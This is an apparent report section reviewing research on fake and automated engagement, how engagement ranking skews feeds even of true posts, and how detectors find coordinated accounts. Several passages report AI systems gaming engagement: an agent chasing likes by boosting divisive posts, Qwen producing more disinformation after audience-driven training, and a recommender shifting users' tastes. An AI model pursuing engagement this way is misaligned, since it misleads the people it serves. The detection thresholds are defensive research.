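The items in these tests reach people only through a recommender. Truong and colleagues instead built a model, SimSoM, in which posts spread from accounts to their followers, as they do on X or Mastodon. They took 10,006 real Twitter accounts from 2017, with the follow links between them, and added about 500 inauthentic accounts.

At each step, an agent either writes a message or re-shares one from its feed, which holds the 15 most recent. The chance that it picks a particular message is proportional to

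appeal × engagement × recency

where engagement is the number of times the accounts it follows have shared the message. Every message also has a quality from 0 to 1, and those from inauthentic accounts always have a quality of 0. The researchers measured the average quality of the messages in genuine users' feeds, compared with a run without inauthentic accounts.

| What the inauthentic accounts did | Quality that remained |
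|---|---|
| Got each genuine user to follow about 10% of them | Less than 50% |
| Made their messages look more popular by sharing them 64 times as much | Less than 70% |
| Made all their messages as appealing as possible | About 70% |
| All three | 30% |

In the second and third rows, each genuine user followed about 1% of the inauthentic accounts.

These figures describe quality, but the design allows exposure to be roughly estimated from them. Among genuine messages, quality is unrelated to appeal, so competition for attention shouldn't change their average quality. If the overall average falls by half, about half the messages in the feed must have come from inauthentic accounts.

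Truong and colleagues conclude that gaining followers is the most harmful tactic, ahead of inflating engagement. This ranking makes sense because in SimSoM, much as with reposts on X, a message can reach genuine users only through accounts they follow. But the comparison depends on how strongly the researchers applied each tactic. At 10%, the average genuine user, who followed about 180 real accounts, would also have had to follow 50 of the 500 fake accounts, which few operators could hope to achieve. At 1%, the number is five, which is more believable.

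Surprisingly, inauthentic accounts did less damage when they sought out influential followers than when they gained followers at random. Their messages were concentrated in the same few feeds, where they competed with one another, and most other users saw fewer of them. But this result is an average over the whole network, and the targeted users were worse off. A campaign meant to reach only a town's council members might therefore succeed even if it counted as less harmful in the SimSoM simulation.

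Estimating exposure from the number of shares can be misleading. In SimSoM, a message with ten times as many re-shares reached only about 3.6 times as many people if it came from a genuine account and about 6.3 times as many if it came from an inauthentic one, so no single multiplier would convert shares into exposure for both.

But SimSoM treats everything inauthentic accounts spread as worthless, so it can't represent the campaign for Maria's post, in which fake accounts boost a true statement by a real person. It also leaves out personalised recommendations of strangers' posts, which now make up much of what people see on large platforms.

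### Five ways to sort the same forum

Reddit users can choose how to sort posts, and some sorting rules may be easier to manipulate than others. To test this, Mehta, State and colleagues (2022) simulated the site with and without coordinated accounts in *Estimating the Impact of Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on Content Recommendations*. They modelled 2,500 users on the histories of people who were active in Reddit's main forum for US politics, and tested five sorting rules with similar amounts of coordinated activity.

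The "Controversial" rule, which promotes posts with many up-votes and many down-votes, greatly increased views of disinformation over time. The "Rising" rule, which promotes recent posts with many comments and up-votes, almost eliminated them. The second result is odd because a rule that rewards sudden activity seems easy to exploit, and the paper does not explain it.

The paper is also unclear about what the coordinated accounts did. It presents the results as a test of "brigading", in which a group votes other people's posts down, but also describes the accounts as choosing content to amplify. If they were voting posts down, the result for "Controversial" would make sense, because down-votes can help a post under that rule. An attack on Tom's post could then bring it more readers. Mehta and colleagues call the results preliminary and give no effect sizes in the text, so the study is better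 evidence that the sorting rule matters than that any particular rule is safest.

### How much carries over to a real feed

The direction of these results is easier to trust than their size. A ranker that ignores engagement can't rank a post higher because of fake engagement, and one that adds up interactions probably will. But a figure such as 0.470 comes from one dataset, one ranker and one campaign.

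The campaigns were also very large for the populations they targeted. In *CoSimRec*, 1,120 coordinated interactions entered a world of 200 agents. When the researchers raised the number of users to 500 and then 1,000 without enlarging the campaign, the lift on LastFM fell, because the same campaign had to compete for many more places. The lift measured with 200 users therefore shouldn't be applied to a platform with millions. Large platforms may still be vulnerable, since an operator could make up for the difference by using more accounts.

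The simulated people are another weak point. The main experiments use the same rules of behaviour for news, films and music, although people surely don't choose them in the same way. To see how much this matters, the researchers had a small language model, GPT-5 nano, score how appealing items would be to some of the users. Its scores agreed only moderately with those from the original rules (a correlation of 0.44 to 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement). In one of these tests, on MIND, the lift was 0.0019, too small to distinguish from zero, but the test ran for only 3 steps instead of 30, so the feedback loop had little time to take effect. A language model's guesses about what people would like also don't show that either set of scores is right.

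Later studies have made SimSoM's users more realistic. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) used 81.6 million tweets to make a few users far more active than the rest. *If It Looks Like a User* (2026) tried 5,040 combinations of settings to match the quality of real posts about vaccines. But a model that reproduces what people normally share could still mispredict how they respond to a coordinated campaign.

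In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, language-model agents chose what to boost, but the feed did not rank posts by engagement. *CoSimRec*'s rankers respond to engagement, but its coordinated accounts follow a policy fixed in advance. Neither study tests what agents would do if they could see which of their likes had worked.

Checking a simulation against exposure on a real platform is harder, but possible. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) compared a simulator of X with real posts on four measures, including total engagement and the time replies took to peak, and found no statistically significant differences. This is encouraging but doesn't prove a close match. Average engagement still differed by more than a tenth (17.89 against 15.98), about the size of the effect of one up-vote on Reddit posts in Glenski and Weninger's experiment. The study also compared the simulated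 exposure of 18,884 posts with the number of times X had displayed them, which is the more relevant check for estimating exposure lift.

Even a simulator that predicts normal exposure well could be wrong about how much 200 likes would change it. A stricter test would repeat a live experiment inside the simulation. For example, a simulated Reddit should reproduce how Glenski and Weninger's single up-votes and down-votes changed real scores before anyone uses it to estimate the effect of 200 votes.

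## How pursuing engagement can do harm when every post is acceptable

Exposure lift measures how many more people saw a post, but not whether anyone was harmed. The harm is easy to identify when the post is a lie or a threat. When the post is true and lawful, like Maria's post about the hospital, any harm must come from how the added engagement changes which posts people see, or from what people and rankers infer from that engagement.

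### When likes become the goal

Suppose a construction company sets an agent to win support for the bypass and judges its work by likes. The agent is allowed to boost any acceptable post in favour of the road. One post calmly explains the route, and boosting it would bring in 5 likes from residents. Another is by a man whose father waited forty minutes for an ambulance, and it blames "people who care more about newts". Boosting it would bring in 40. The agent can choose the second post without being set up to start a quarrel, because that post gets more likes. The company hoped to persuade undecided residents, but it may instead excite those who already agreed and annoy the rest.

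People tend to like posts they find useful, so likes are a tolerable proxy for usefulness as long as nobody optimizes for them. They become less reliable as an agent searches more posts for the one with the most likes. The most-liked of ten posts may well make the best argument, but the most-liked of ten thousand is more likely to have succeeded for another reason, such as a joke or an insult. An agent that can like posts itself can raise the count without finding a good post.

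Some evidence suggests that language models choose different posts when asked for engagement. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 100 posts at a time from X, Bluesky or Reddit and asked for the best ten. When asked for posts that would get likes, shares and comments, all three models favoured negative posts and tolerated or even preferred toxic ones. When asked for informative posts, they avoided toxicity. They also made less polarised and more positive selections when asked for "popular" posts than for "engaging" ones, so a client's wording could matter a good deal. But the researchers didn't reward the models for real likes, so the results show what models associate with engagement rather than what an agent would learn from the likes it received.

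### What engagement ranking selects

Platforms have pursued engagement for years, so their rankers provide better evidence of how engagement differs from what people want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranker would have shown each of 806 users with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order. The table shows how the ranker's choices differed from the recent tweets, in standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings normally vary).

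| What users rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| How the tweets made users feel about their opponents | −0.17 |
| Whether users wanted to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Whether users wanted to see such tweets (political only) | −0.18 |

The political tweets that the ranker selected were angrier than the recent tweets, and users wanted them less, even though the ranker had kept people on the site for longer in Twitter's own tests. The survey did not cover whether the tweets were true, but the ranker could have this effect even if none of them were false.

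People's stated preferences are an imperfect standard too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted, the top tweets were less angry and partisan, but largely because the ranking dropped tweets from the other side. A resident who got what she asked for might see even fewer of Tom's posts. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and the study compared the two sets of tweets at a single point in time.

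Newer work on X suggests the same. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a study of 715 users in which posts that clashed with a person's stated values were more likely to enter the "For You" feed than posts that matched them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found no correlation between the engagement-based order of posts and the order produced when people chose which values their feed should promote.

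An agent that avoided hostile posts would probably lose some likes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment that changed how much political hostility people saw on X. The Decoder reported that participants who saw less of it spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. They may still have enjoyed it as much. Northwestern University (2026) reports that a feed designed to limit the influence of extreme users reduced exposure to toxic posts, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

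### Sixteen posts to four

A campaign can also skew what people see without favouring angry posts. Suppose residents have written 200 true and polite posts about the bypass, half describing its benefits and half its drawbacks. The town's page shows the top 20, which would be 10 of each without interference. If automated accounts like some of the posts about benefits, the page shows 16 of those and 4 about drawbacks.

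| | Without added likes | With added likes |
|---|---|---|
| Posts about benefits in the top 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Posts about costs in the top 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Views of posts about benefits, at 500 per place | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Views of posts about costs, at 500 per place | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance that someone who reads five of the 20 at random sees no costs | 1.6% | 28% |

A fact-checker could find nothing wrong in any of the 20 posts. But a resident who takes the page for a fair sample of the arguments will think four in five favour the road. More than a quarter of residents who read five posts will see no drawbacks at all.

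An even split isn't always right, since 16 to 4 might give a better picture than 10 to 10 if the costs were trivial. The new list is a problem because neither the residents' reactions nor the merits of the posts produced it.

It is less clear how much such a change would affect opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly gave active American users an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement and made political opinions more conservative. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms had found no political effects. Selecting which posts people see can therefore change their opinions, at least sometimes. But these experiments changed people's whole feeds and did not limit them to true posts, so they don't show how swapping six posts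 would affect opinions in a town.

The swap also harmed the people who wrote the six posts that dropped out. Together they lost 3,000 views, and they may never find out, because a post the platform didn't show looks much like one nobody cared about. The page in this example covers only the bypass. In a general feed, the extra posts about the hospital might instead push out something unrelated to the campaign, such as a notice about a school closure.

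### A false count of people

Of the 214 likes under Maria's post, 14 came from residents who made up their own minds, and one operator accounts for the other 200. The total looks like the judgement of 214 people, so anyone who uses it to guess what the town thinks will be badly wrong, even if every word of the post is accurate.

In Stuff, Menczer calls the result of such tactics "synthetic consensus". He argues that a steady chorus of seemingly independent voices can make radical ideas seem mainstream, even after someone has debunked the individual claims. Likes are even harder to counter because they contain no claim to debunk.

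The experiments on social proof support part of this argument. Visible counts changed what people downloaded, rated and signed, though the effect on petitions was tiny. But the experiments didn't measure what people believed about their neighbours. Residents could plausibly see 214 likes, decide that the matter was settled and stay home from the council meeting, but this is still conjecture.

### Burying a post

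Downvotes and reports can skew which posts people see without promoting any of them. The simplified ranking formula in Brown shows why this might be efficient. It adds 1 times the probability that the viewer will like the post, but subtracts 6 times the probability that the account is fake and 7 times the probability that the post is low-quality news. If false reports raised the estimated probability that Tom's account is fake from 0% to 10%, his post's score would fall by 0.6, as much as if the probability of a like fell by 60 percentage points.

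Without penalties like these, feeds would fill up with spam. They become a problem when the ranker can't distinguish a bad post from one that somebody wants to get rid of. The best evidence that negative signals can suppress a post is the damage that single downvotes did to Reddit comments. The effect of false reports is more speculative, because it depends on how carefully a platform checks them.

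### What creators learn from false feedback

Creators watch their numbers. If Maria thinks her 214 likes reflect the town's opinion, she may stop posting about the library and write about the hospital every day, and other people may copy her. The false signal will then have changed which posts are available to select from, and removing the likes won't supply the posts people would otherwise have written.

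Creators may plausibly adapt to what a ranker rewards, but the evidence is thin. Milli and colleagues discuss this possibility, but their data can't show it. Oda and colleagues gave awards to Reddit users, who did not write significantly more as a result, though rewarding one kind of post might still change what people write about.

The evidence is firmer for language models that write posts. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models turn news articles into social media posts. Another model simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities and chose between competing posts, and the two models were then trained on the chosen ones. With the more elaborate of two training methods, posts by the trained version of Alibaba's Qwen beat the original model's in 57.5% of comparisons. The share of its posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%,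 although it was instructed to stay truthful. For example, one post put a death toll at 80 when the article had reported at least 78.

The abstract's figure for this, "188.6% more disinformation", is correct for Qwen with that method. But the same training reduced disinformation in posts by Meta's Llama from 7.78% to 5.53%. Harmful behaviour increased in nine of ten comparisons across the sales, election and social media tasks, so the Qwen result isn't the only evidence for the general concern.

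El and Zou's models wrote the posts, so the harm appeared in the text, where somebody could check it against the article. An agent that only likes and shares other people's posts can respond to the same pressure for engagement through what it selects, without writing anything false.

### What the ranker learns

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes an experiment in which a video platform briefly boosted sleep reminders, videos of 28 celebrities telling people watching between 1 and 5 a.m. that it was time for bed. Late-night use went up, and the experiment's effects lasted for weeks. It shows that a brief change can have unexpected results when a ranker learns from it.

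According to the researchers, the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrities. It learned this from their reactions to the reminders and then offered them more celebrity videos. People stayed up later, even though the videos were harmless and the purpose was kind. Because the reactions were real, the recommender learned what these users actually liked. Fake likes would mislead it, and residents might correct the mistake by ignoring what it showed them next, so any effect of fake likes might not last as long.

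Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) tested in *Behind the Prompt* whether poor signals make a model worse. They trained a simple model to predict upvotes on Moltbook and gradually replaced data from well-established agents with data from agents that had low reputations, unverified accounts or few followers. When the weaker group supplied half the data, the model's AUC fell from 0.640 to 0.586. AUC is the chance that a model scores an item that got an upvote above one that didn't. Guessing would get 0.5, so the model lost nearly 40% of its advantage over guessing.

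The loss might be smaller or larger on a platform for people. The data covered the first 12 days of a forum without human members, the model was much simpler than X's ranker, and the weaker agents were not necessarily fake or coordinated. Engagement can also be uninformative when nobody means any harm. The research accounts in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* were told to like a post, follow its author or open the replies at least once every five posts, to give the ranker something to learn from. Some of their likes may have reflected that rule more than the invented persona's tastes.

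### Recommenders that change what people want

A ranker normally gets engagement by predicting what people like, but one optimized for engagement over a long period may get more by changing their tastes, since some tastes are easier to satisfy than others.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with simulated users. It represented each user's tastes as a direction on a circle. Users engaged more with items that lay in a similar direction, and they gradually moved towards tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy. Users whose tastes lay in certain directions also behaved more predictably, which made them easier to engage. The paper compared a recommender that maximised engagement at each step with others that maximised it over time.

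| Recommender | Engagement | Value of the same items by users' original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, so it would have looked excellent by that measure. But it did this by leading users to a part of the circle where they happily chose items that were worth nothing to them by their original tastes. The penalty prevented most of this shift, but engagement fell below that of the short-sighted recommender.

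Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a recommender would benefit from changing users' tastes, and they acknowledge that this isn't true of all real settings. An outside agent has less power than a recommender because it can influence only a few of the posts a person sees. An agent with months to raise likes for posts supporting the bypass would have a reason to cultivate an audience that enjoys arguing about the road, but whether it could is conjecture.

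A change in taste isn't necessarily bad, either. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that people often consent to it. Someone who follows a cookery channel may hope to learn to like cooking. Consent is a weaker defence of a hidden campaign, because the residents don't know there is anything to consent to.

### Influence nobody intended

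In every case so far, a person or an agent was trying to raise a number, but personal assistants could skew a feed without anyone trying to. Suppose 1,000 residents each like one of two equally good posts. If they choose independently, chance will leave an average gap of about 25 likes. If their assistants choose for them, and a shared leaning gives each assistant a 55% chance of picking the first post, the average gap becomes 100. Someone examining a single assistant would notice little, because its choices would be almost as random as a coin toss.

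Models seem to share leanings. When Pagan and colleagues gave models only the instruction "Rank these posts", the posts the models selected scored 0.21 higher for polarisation, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the posts they chose from. The models therefore leaned towards polarised posts even when nobody had asked for engagement, and only a request for controversial posts produced a bigger difference.

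A follow-up, *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026), examined whose posts gain from this. It used 10,000 posts by 1,000 X users who had described their age, politics and other characteristics in a survey. Three models, given only the text, favoured posts that were longer, more negative and more opinionated, especially about news and social issues. Left-leaning authors' share of the chosen posts was 3.8 percentage points higher than their share of the rest. Right-leaning authors' share was 2.6 points higher, and centrists' was 4.9 points lower. In the bypass debate, the neighbour who thinks the road has some advantages and some drawbacks might be the most likely to lose out.

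Visible engagement shifted the models' choices toward popular posts. When Pagan and colleagues added likes, reposts and account details, the average number of likes on the chosen posts rose from 2.8 to 7.8, and the average following of the accounts that posted them rose from about 57,000 to 116,000. A few very popular accounts can have a large effect on such averages, and likes explained only about 2% of the variation in what the models chose. But the result suggests that the 200 fake likes under Maria's post could sway residents' assistants as well as the residents.

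In both studies, models chose posts without any information about a particular reader. An assistant that knows its user has elderly parents might make choices less similar to those of other people's assistants. Choosing a post also differs from liking one on a user's behalf, and the models tested, which included GPT-4o Mini, are no longer current.

Agents' behaviour on Moltbook hints at what happens when they do have some individuality. Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, tried to predict which new forums agents would post in. Suggesting the most popular forums worked about as well as the best of the other methods, and better than those designed to learn each agent's tastes. Using the agents' descriptions of themselves hardly helped. One possible reason is that many agents run on the same models, but the researchers couldn't see which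 model was behind each account.

Research on markets suggests how far this might go. In the simulations in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), AI agents choosing freight carriers concentrated on a single carrier on the first day, before any carrier had a track record. Because that carrier had limited capacity, the excess demand spread to others within days. Posts have no capacity limit, so nothing comparable would stop assistants from all liking the same one unless the ranker or their users intervened.

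The posts that benefit may depend on which model the agents use. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that shopping agents built on different models gave the same products very different market shares, and *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites evidence that a model update can shift those shares substantially. If agents choose posts in a similar way, a software update could suddenly rearrange the town's feed even though the residents' views hadn't changed.

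### Fans, activists and advertisers do it too

Fans organise to push a new single up the charts, activists ask supporters to share a petition, and companies buy advertisements. All of them get more people to see lawful speech, and few people would want to stop them. If 200 real supporters of the bypass had liked the posts about its benefits, the top 20 might also have gone from 10 and 10 to 16 and 4. A skewed selection alone can't make the automated campaign wrong, or every successful campaign would be wrong too.

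One reply is that the automated campaign deceives people about how many others agree, because one operator runs 200 accounts that look like 200 separate supporters. This argument is persuasive wherever the platform displays a count, although a fan who runs five accounts deceives people in the same way on a smaller scale.

Real people's likes may also be insincere. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses users who jointly give high ratings to items they would otherwise have rated zero, to change what a recommender promotes. A platform that seeks only to maximise total engagement can benefit from this protest. These users mislead the recommender about their tastes, but each one counted is still a real person. Where the platform hides its counts, fake likes also mislead only the recommender, so the objection to them is much closer to the objection to the protest.

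Advertisements also differ in that they usually carry the advertiser's name. A resident can discount an advertisement for that reason, but not the construction company's likes if she doesn't know that the company is involved. AI agents could make such hidden control harder to expose. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that an observer can't tell from a single post whether an agent acted by itself or followed a private instruction, because some instruction could always have produced the same post. A like would give the observer even less evidence. Secrecy isn't always wrong, as the protesters who hid their names during the Arab Spring show. It is most objectionable when it hides an interest that would change how people interpret a like, follow or share.

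Reach alone is the weakest argument that engagement can do harm when every post is acceptable. A footballer with ten million followers can probably do more for a post with one share than 200 obscure accounts can with their likes, and nobody would call that manipulation. Automation matters more because it removes the need to persuade people. An activist who wants 200 likes has to persuade 200 people, any of whom can refuse, and an unpopular cause soon runs out of volunteers, whereas someone running automated accounts needs only the accounts. How much this matters in practice depends on whether the accounts can change what appears in people's feeds, and most of the operations that Anthropic described got little engagement from real people.

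None of the three replies deals easily with the personal assistants. Two hundred assistants would each act for a different real resident, and no hidden client would direct them. The top 20 could still end up split 16 to 4, and no operator would be to blame.

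## Detecting accounts that engage in coordination

A single like gives almost no information about where it came from. Detectors therefore compare accounts and look for groups whose likes, follows or shares overlap more than those of independent users would. Strong overlap can show that the accounts probably acted together, but identifying who ran them requires other evidence.

### Accounts with nothing to read

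Many detectors rely on what accounts write. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026), a study of Chinese-language activity on Japanese-language X, defines accounts as coordinated if they mostly post wording that several accounts use and at least one repeats. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) compares accounts' hashtags, links, images and wording, as well as whom they retweet. These methods have almost nothing to analyze when an account only likes posts. Such an account may have a profile picture and a short biography, but having these doesn't distinguish it from millions of other accounts.

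A like leaves a record of which account liked what, and when. The platform may also know the internet address it came from. Reading Maria's post wouldn't help detect the coordination, because a real person wrote it and its text contains no clue about the likes.

### From likes to groups of accounts

Most methods turn these records into suspects in roughly the same way:

1. Link each account to the items it acted on. For likes and shares the items are posts, and for follows they are other accounts.
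2. Give rare items more weight than popular ones.
3. Compute how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Compare that similarity with what chance would produce.
5. Connect the pairs that remain surprising, and look for clusters.
6. Have people review the clusters.

Suppose two accounts have each liked four posts and have three of them in common. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, which runs from 0 to 1, like the co-retweet similarity in Orlando and colleagues' simulation. If every post counts equally,

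similarity = 3 ÷ √(4 × 4) = 0.75.

A result of 0.75 means little if the posts were popular. If the town's page had only five posts about the bypass, any two residents who each liked four of them would have at least three in common, so 0.75 would be the lowest possible result. If the two accounts had each picked four posts at random from 1,000, the chance that they shared three or more would be about 1 in 10 million. But a town with 10,000 accounts has nearly 50 million pairs, so about five pairs would still match this closely by chance.

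Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, weight each item by ln(1 + N ÷ n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. With 10,000 accounts, a post that 5,000 of them liked gets a weight of 1.1 and a post that ten of them liked gets 6.9. The same overlap of three posts in four can then produce very different results:

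| The three posts in common | The one post each account liked separately | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| As popular as the others | As popular as the others | 0.75 |
| 5,000 likes each | 10 likes | 0.07 |
| 10 likes each | 5,000 likes | 0.99 |

Weighting doesn't correct for very active accounts, which overlap with one another simply because they do so much. Silva and colleagues therefore estimated how similar accounts would be if they used items at random, with each account's activity and each item's popularity held fixed. They drew 100,000 random similarities for each combination of activity levels. For two equally active accounts, the typical chance similarity rose from about 0.2 when each had used ten hashtags to above 0.9 when each had used 500.

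Their data on a Cuban influence operation include a real case like the example above. Two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. Fewer than 1% of the random draws were as similar for the less active pair, compared with more than 90% for the busier pair. A rule that flagged every pair above 0.7 would have flagged both.

Silva and colleagues then combined the evidence from retweets, hashtags and links to rank accounts in nine operations that a platform had already identified. The best version had an average AUC of about 0.75, meaning that it ranked an operation's account above an ordinary one about three times in four. But its results varied widely, from almost perfect for a Venezuelan and a Cuban operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, which is worse than guessing.

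The ranking also leaves out accounts that did too little to compare. An account needed at least ten qualifying posts and ten different items of one kind. Only about half of the operations' accounts met this threshold. If the 200 accounts had liked Maria's post and nothing else, the ranking would not have included them.

### When a cluster is evidence

Clustering software finds clusters in almost anything, including random data. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) searched for groups in the networks of 26 known operations, looking separately at seven kinds of action, such as reposts and replies. It found unusually dense groups in nearly every network, even where those groups captured the operation's accounts no better than a random selection did. A dense cluster is therefore a reason to look closer but isn't evidence of coordination by itself.

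How easy coordination seems to detect depends heavily on what the investigator attributes to chance. One test made no allowance for daily routines or viral posts, so people who acted at the same time for those reasons looked coordinated. Another allowed for the rush of activity that follows a viral post. The operation should have been easy to detect in 84% of the networks under the first test and in 36% under the second.

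Their best combination, which used reposts, had a median F1 of 0.62. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of the operation's accounts that the method finds, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers gave the method the number of accounts to look for, which made the task easier.

They also calculated how strong the evidence has to be for a group of a given size. Each pair of accounts gets a p-value, the probability that chance alone would make their actions so close in time, and a score of −ln(p) − 1. This score averages zero if the accounts are independent. For a group of *k* accounts among *n*, two practical tests can detect that the group exists if its average score exceeds the smaller of

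√n ÷ (k − 1) and √(2n(n − 1)) ÷ (k(k − 1)).

Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 200 needs an average score of 0.36 to be detected, and a group of 20 needs 5.3. These scores correspond to a p-value of about 0.26 for a typical pair in the larger group and 0.002 in the smaller one, compared with 0.37 for independent accounts. A large campaign can therefore be detected from many weak coincidences, but a small one can be detected only if its coincidences are strong.

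The formulas assume that every pair can be tested and that the pairs' scores are independent, but real data don't satisfy these assumptions. Detecting that a group exists is also easier than identifying its members.

### Likes and follows in lockstep

The most impressive results for likes and follows come from inside Facebook, where researchers could see every like and when it arrived. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that searched for accounts liking the same Pages (the public profiles of organisations) at around the same times. Nobody could be certain whether an individual like was genuine, so the researchers defined suspicious behaviour by its pattern alone. They reasoned that accounts are hard to get, so an operator has to reuse the same few across many Pages.

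The program looks for groups of accounts that all liked the same Pages, with the likes for each Page falling inside a short window. Suppose the settings require at least 50 accounts, at least ten Pages and a window of two hours. Fifty accounts would qualify if they all liked a bakery on Monday morning, a gym on Wednesday afternoon and eight other Pages in similar bursts, but not if they had only liked one viral Page within two hours. A looser version lets each account miss some of the Pages.

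Under this definition, a burst of likes on Maria's post alone would not be suspicious. The 200 accounts would stand out only once the operator had used them to like other posts too. By 2013, Facebook was running CopyCatch on a network of more than a billion users.

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) extended the idea to follows, photo uploads and other actions. In its system, SynchroTrap, two actions match if they happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour, and have the same target or come from the same internet address. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matched actions divided by the number of distinct actions. If two accounts each follow four people and three of the follows match, their similarity is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. This is lower than the cosine similarity for the same overlap, so thresholds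 from one system don't carry over to another.

SynchroTrap then groups similar accounts and flags any group above a certain size. An Instagram campaign of about 7,000 accounts showed why it helps to look at groups. The accounts followed the same people in batches and then all became inactive, whereas the timing of ordinary users' follows had very little in common.

In one month, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts and 1,156 large campaigns on Facebook and Instagram. Security specialists inspected a random sample and judged more than 99% of the flags correct. That figure covers only the accounts SynchroTrap caught, not the ones it missed. The total includes real people's accounts that attackers had hijacked and accounts that uploaded spam. Both Facebook systems are more than a decade old, so their success doesn't show how well they would do against AI agents.

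### Networks built from shares

Outsiders can usually see who shared a post more easily than who liked it, so academic research has concentrated on shares. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general method for linking accounts by any behaviour they have in common, and tries it in five case studies. *Israel-Hamas War on X* still uses this framework, and filters out accounts linked to fewer than five different items.

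Luceri and colleagues built on this in 2024 by combining several networks of similar behaviour and considering both each account's closest partners and its position in the whole network. A ranking of this kind, tested by Silva and colleagues, did better than their best overall method on one Iranian operation (an AUC of 0.79 against 0.63) and worse on another (0.22 against 0.34). An investigator who doesn't know what kind of operation to expect can't tell in advance which ranking to trust.

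A fixed time window, such as five minutes or six hours, may suit one coordinated campaign and miss another. In *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025) replace the sharp cut-off with a weight that declines gradually, so two accounts that share the same post a minute apart count for more than two that share it a day apart. They also analyse each kind of action in its own network. Otherwise, many unrelated likes could hide a clear pattern in shares, and two different actions could look equivalent just because they happened at the same time.

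Combining different kinds of evidence should help when accounts coordinate in several ways. Iannucci and colleagues (2026) calculated that three equally strong and independent kinds of evidence would lower the required score by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. The actual gain was smaller because most pairs of accounts overlapped in only one or two kinds of action, and different parts of an operation often did different jobs.

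### Changes in an account's behaviour

Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, look for accounts whose behaviour changes in similar ways over time. They write an account's history as a string such as "p.T.r", which means a reply, a post and a reshare with long pauses between them. The version that works best for coordinated accounts splits the string wherever the account was inactive for more than an hour, then measures how much each session differs from the one before. A classifier then labels the account by comparing twenty numbers that summarise these differences with the same numbers for accounts that are already labelled.

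The method works because accounts in the same campaign tended to change in similar ways, even when they did not share the same posts. Across 32 campaigns, it had an average F1 of 0.88. Comparing accounts by their retweets scored 0.53, by their hashtags 0.56 and by the timing of their activity 0.76.

The comparison makes the new method look somewhat better than it is. Each test used equal numbers of campaign and ordinary accounts. When classifying an account, the classifier also had the correct labels of the other accounts in the data, which an investigator facing a new campaign would lack. Ariyarathne and colleagues leave follows and reactions to future work, so their current method couldn't assess an account that only likes posts.

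### Starting from a distorted total

*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) describes a method that first checks whether a set of ratings looks abnormal, without considering who gave them. It then checks whether the same accounts keep turning up in abnormal sets. The methods above all start with the accounts instead.

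For each block of reviews, the method measures how far the ratings depart from the product's usual pattern and subtracts the departure expected by chance. The block's score is positive if its ratings depart more than expected and negative if they depart less. An account's score is the sum of the scores of all the blocks that contain its reviews. For example, an account with one review in each of three blocks that scored 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2 would get 0.4.

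Guo and colleagues tested this on historical Amazon reviews. In each block of 30 reviews, they changed six ratings to five stars and assigned them to invented accounts. They kept the false ratings the same and varied how many each account gave. The table shows how well two methods separated the invented accounts from real reviewers, measured by AUC (also called ROC-AUC).

| False ratings per invented account | ROC-AUC, distorted totals | ROC-AUC, counting each account's reviews |
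|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.498 |
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 0.626 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.706 | 1.000 |
| 16 | 0.797 | 1.000 |

The rise from 0.500 to 0.797 shows that reuse makes accounts easier to detect. Counting reviews worked far better, because hardly any real reviewer in the comparison appeared more than once.

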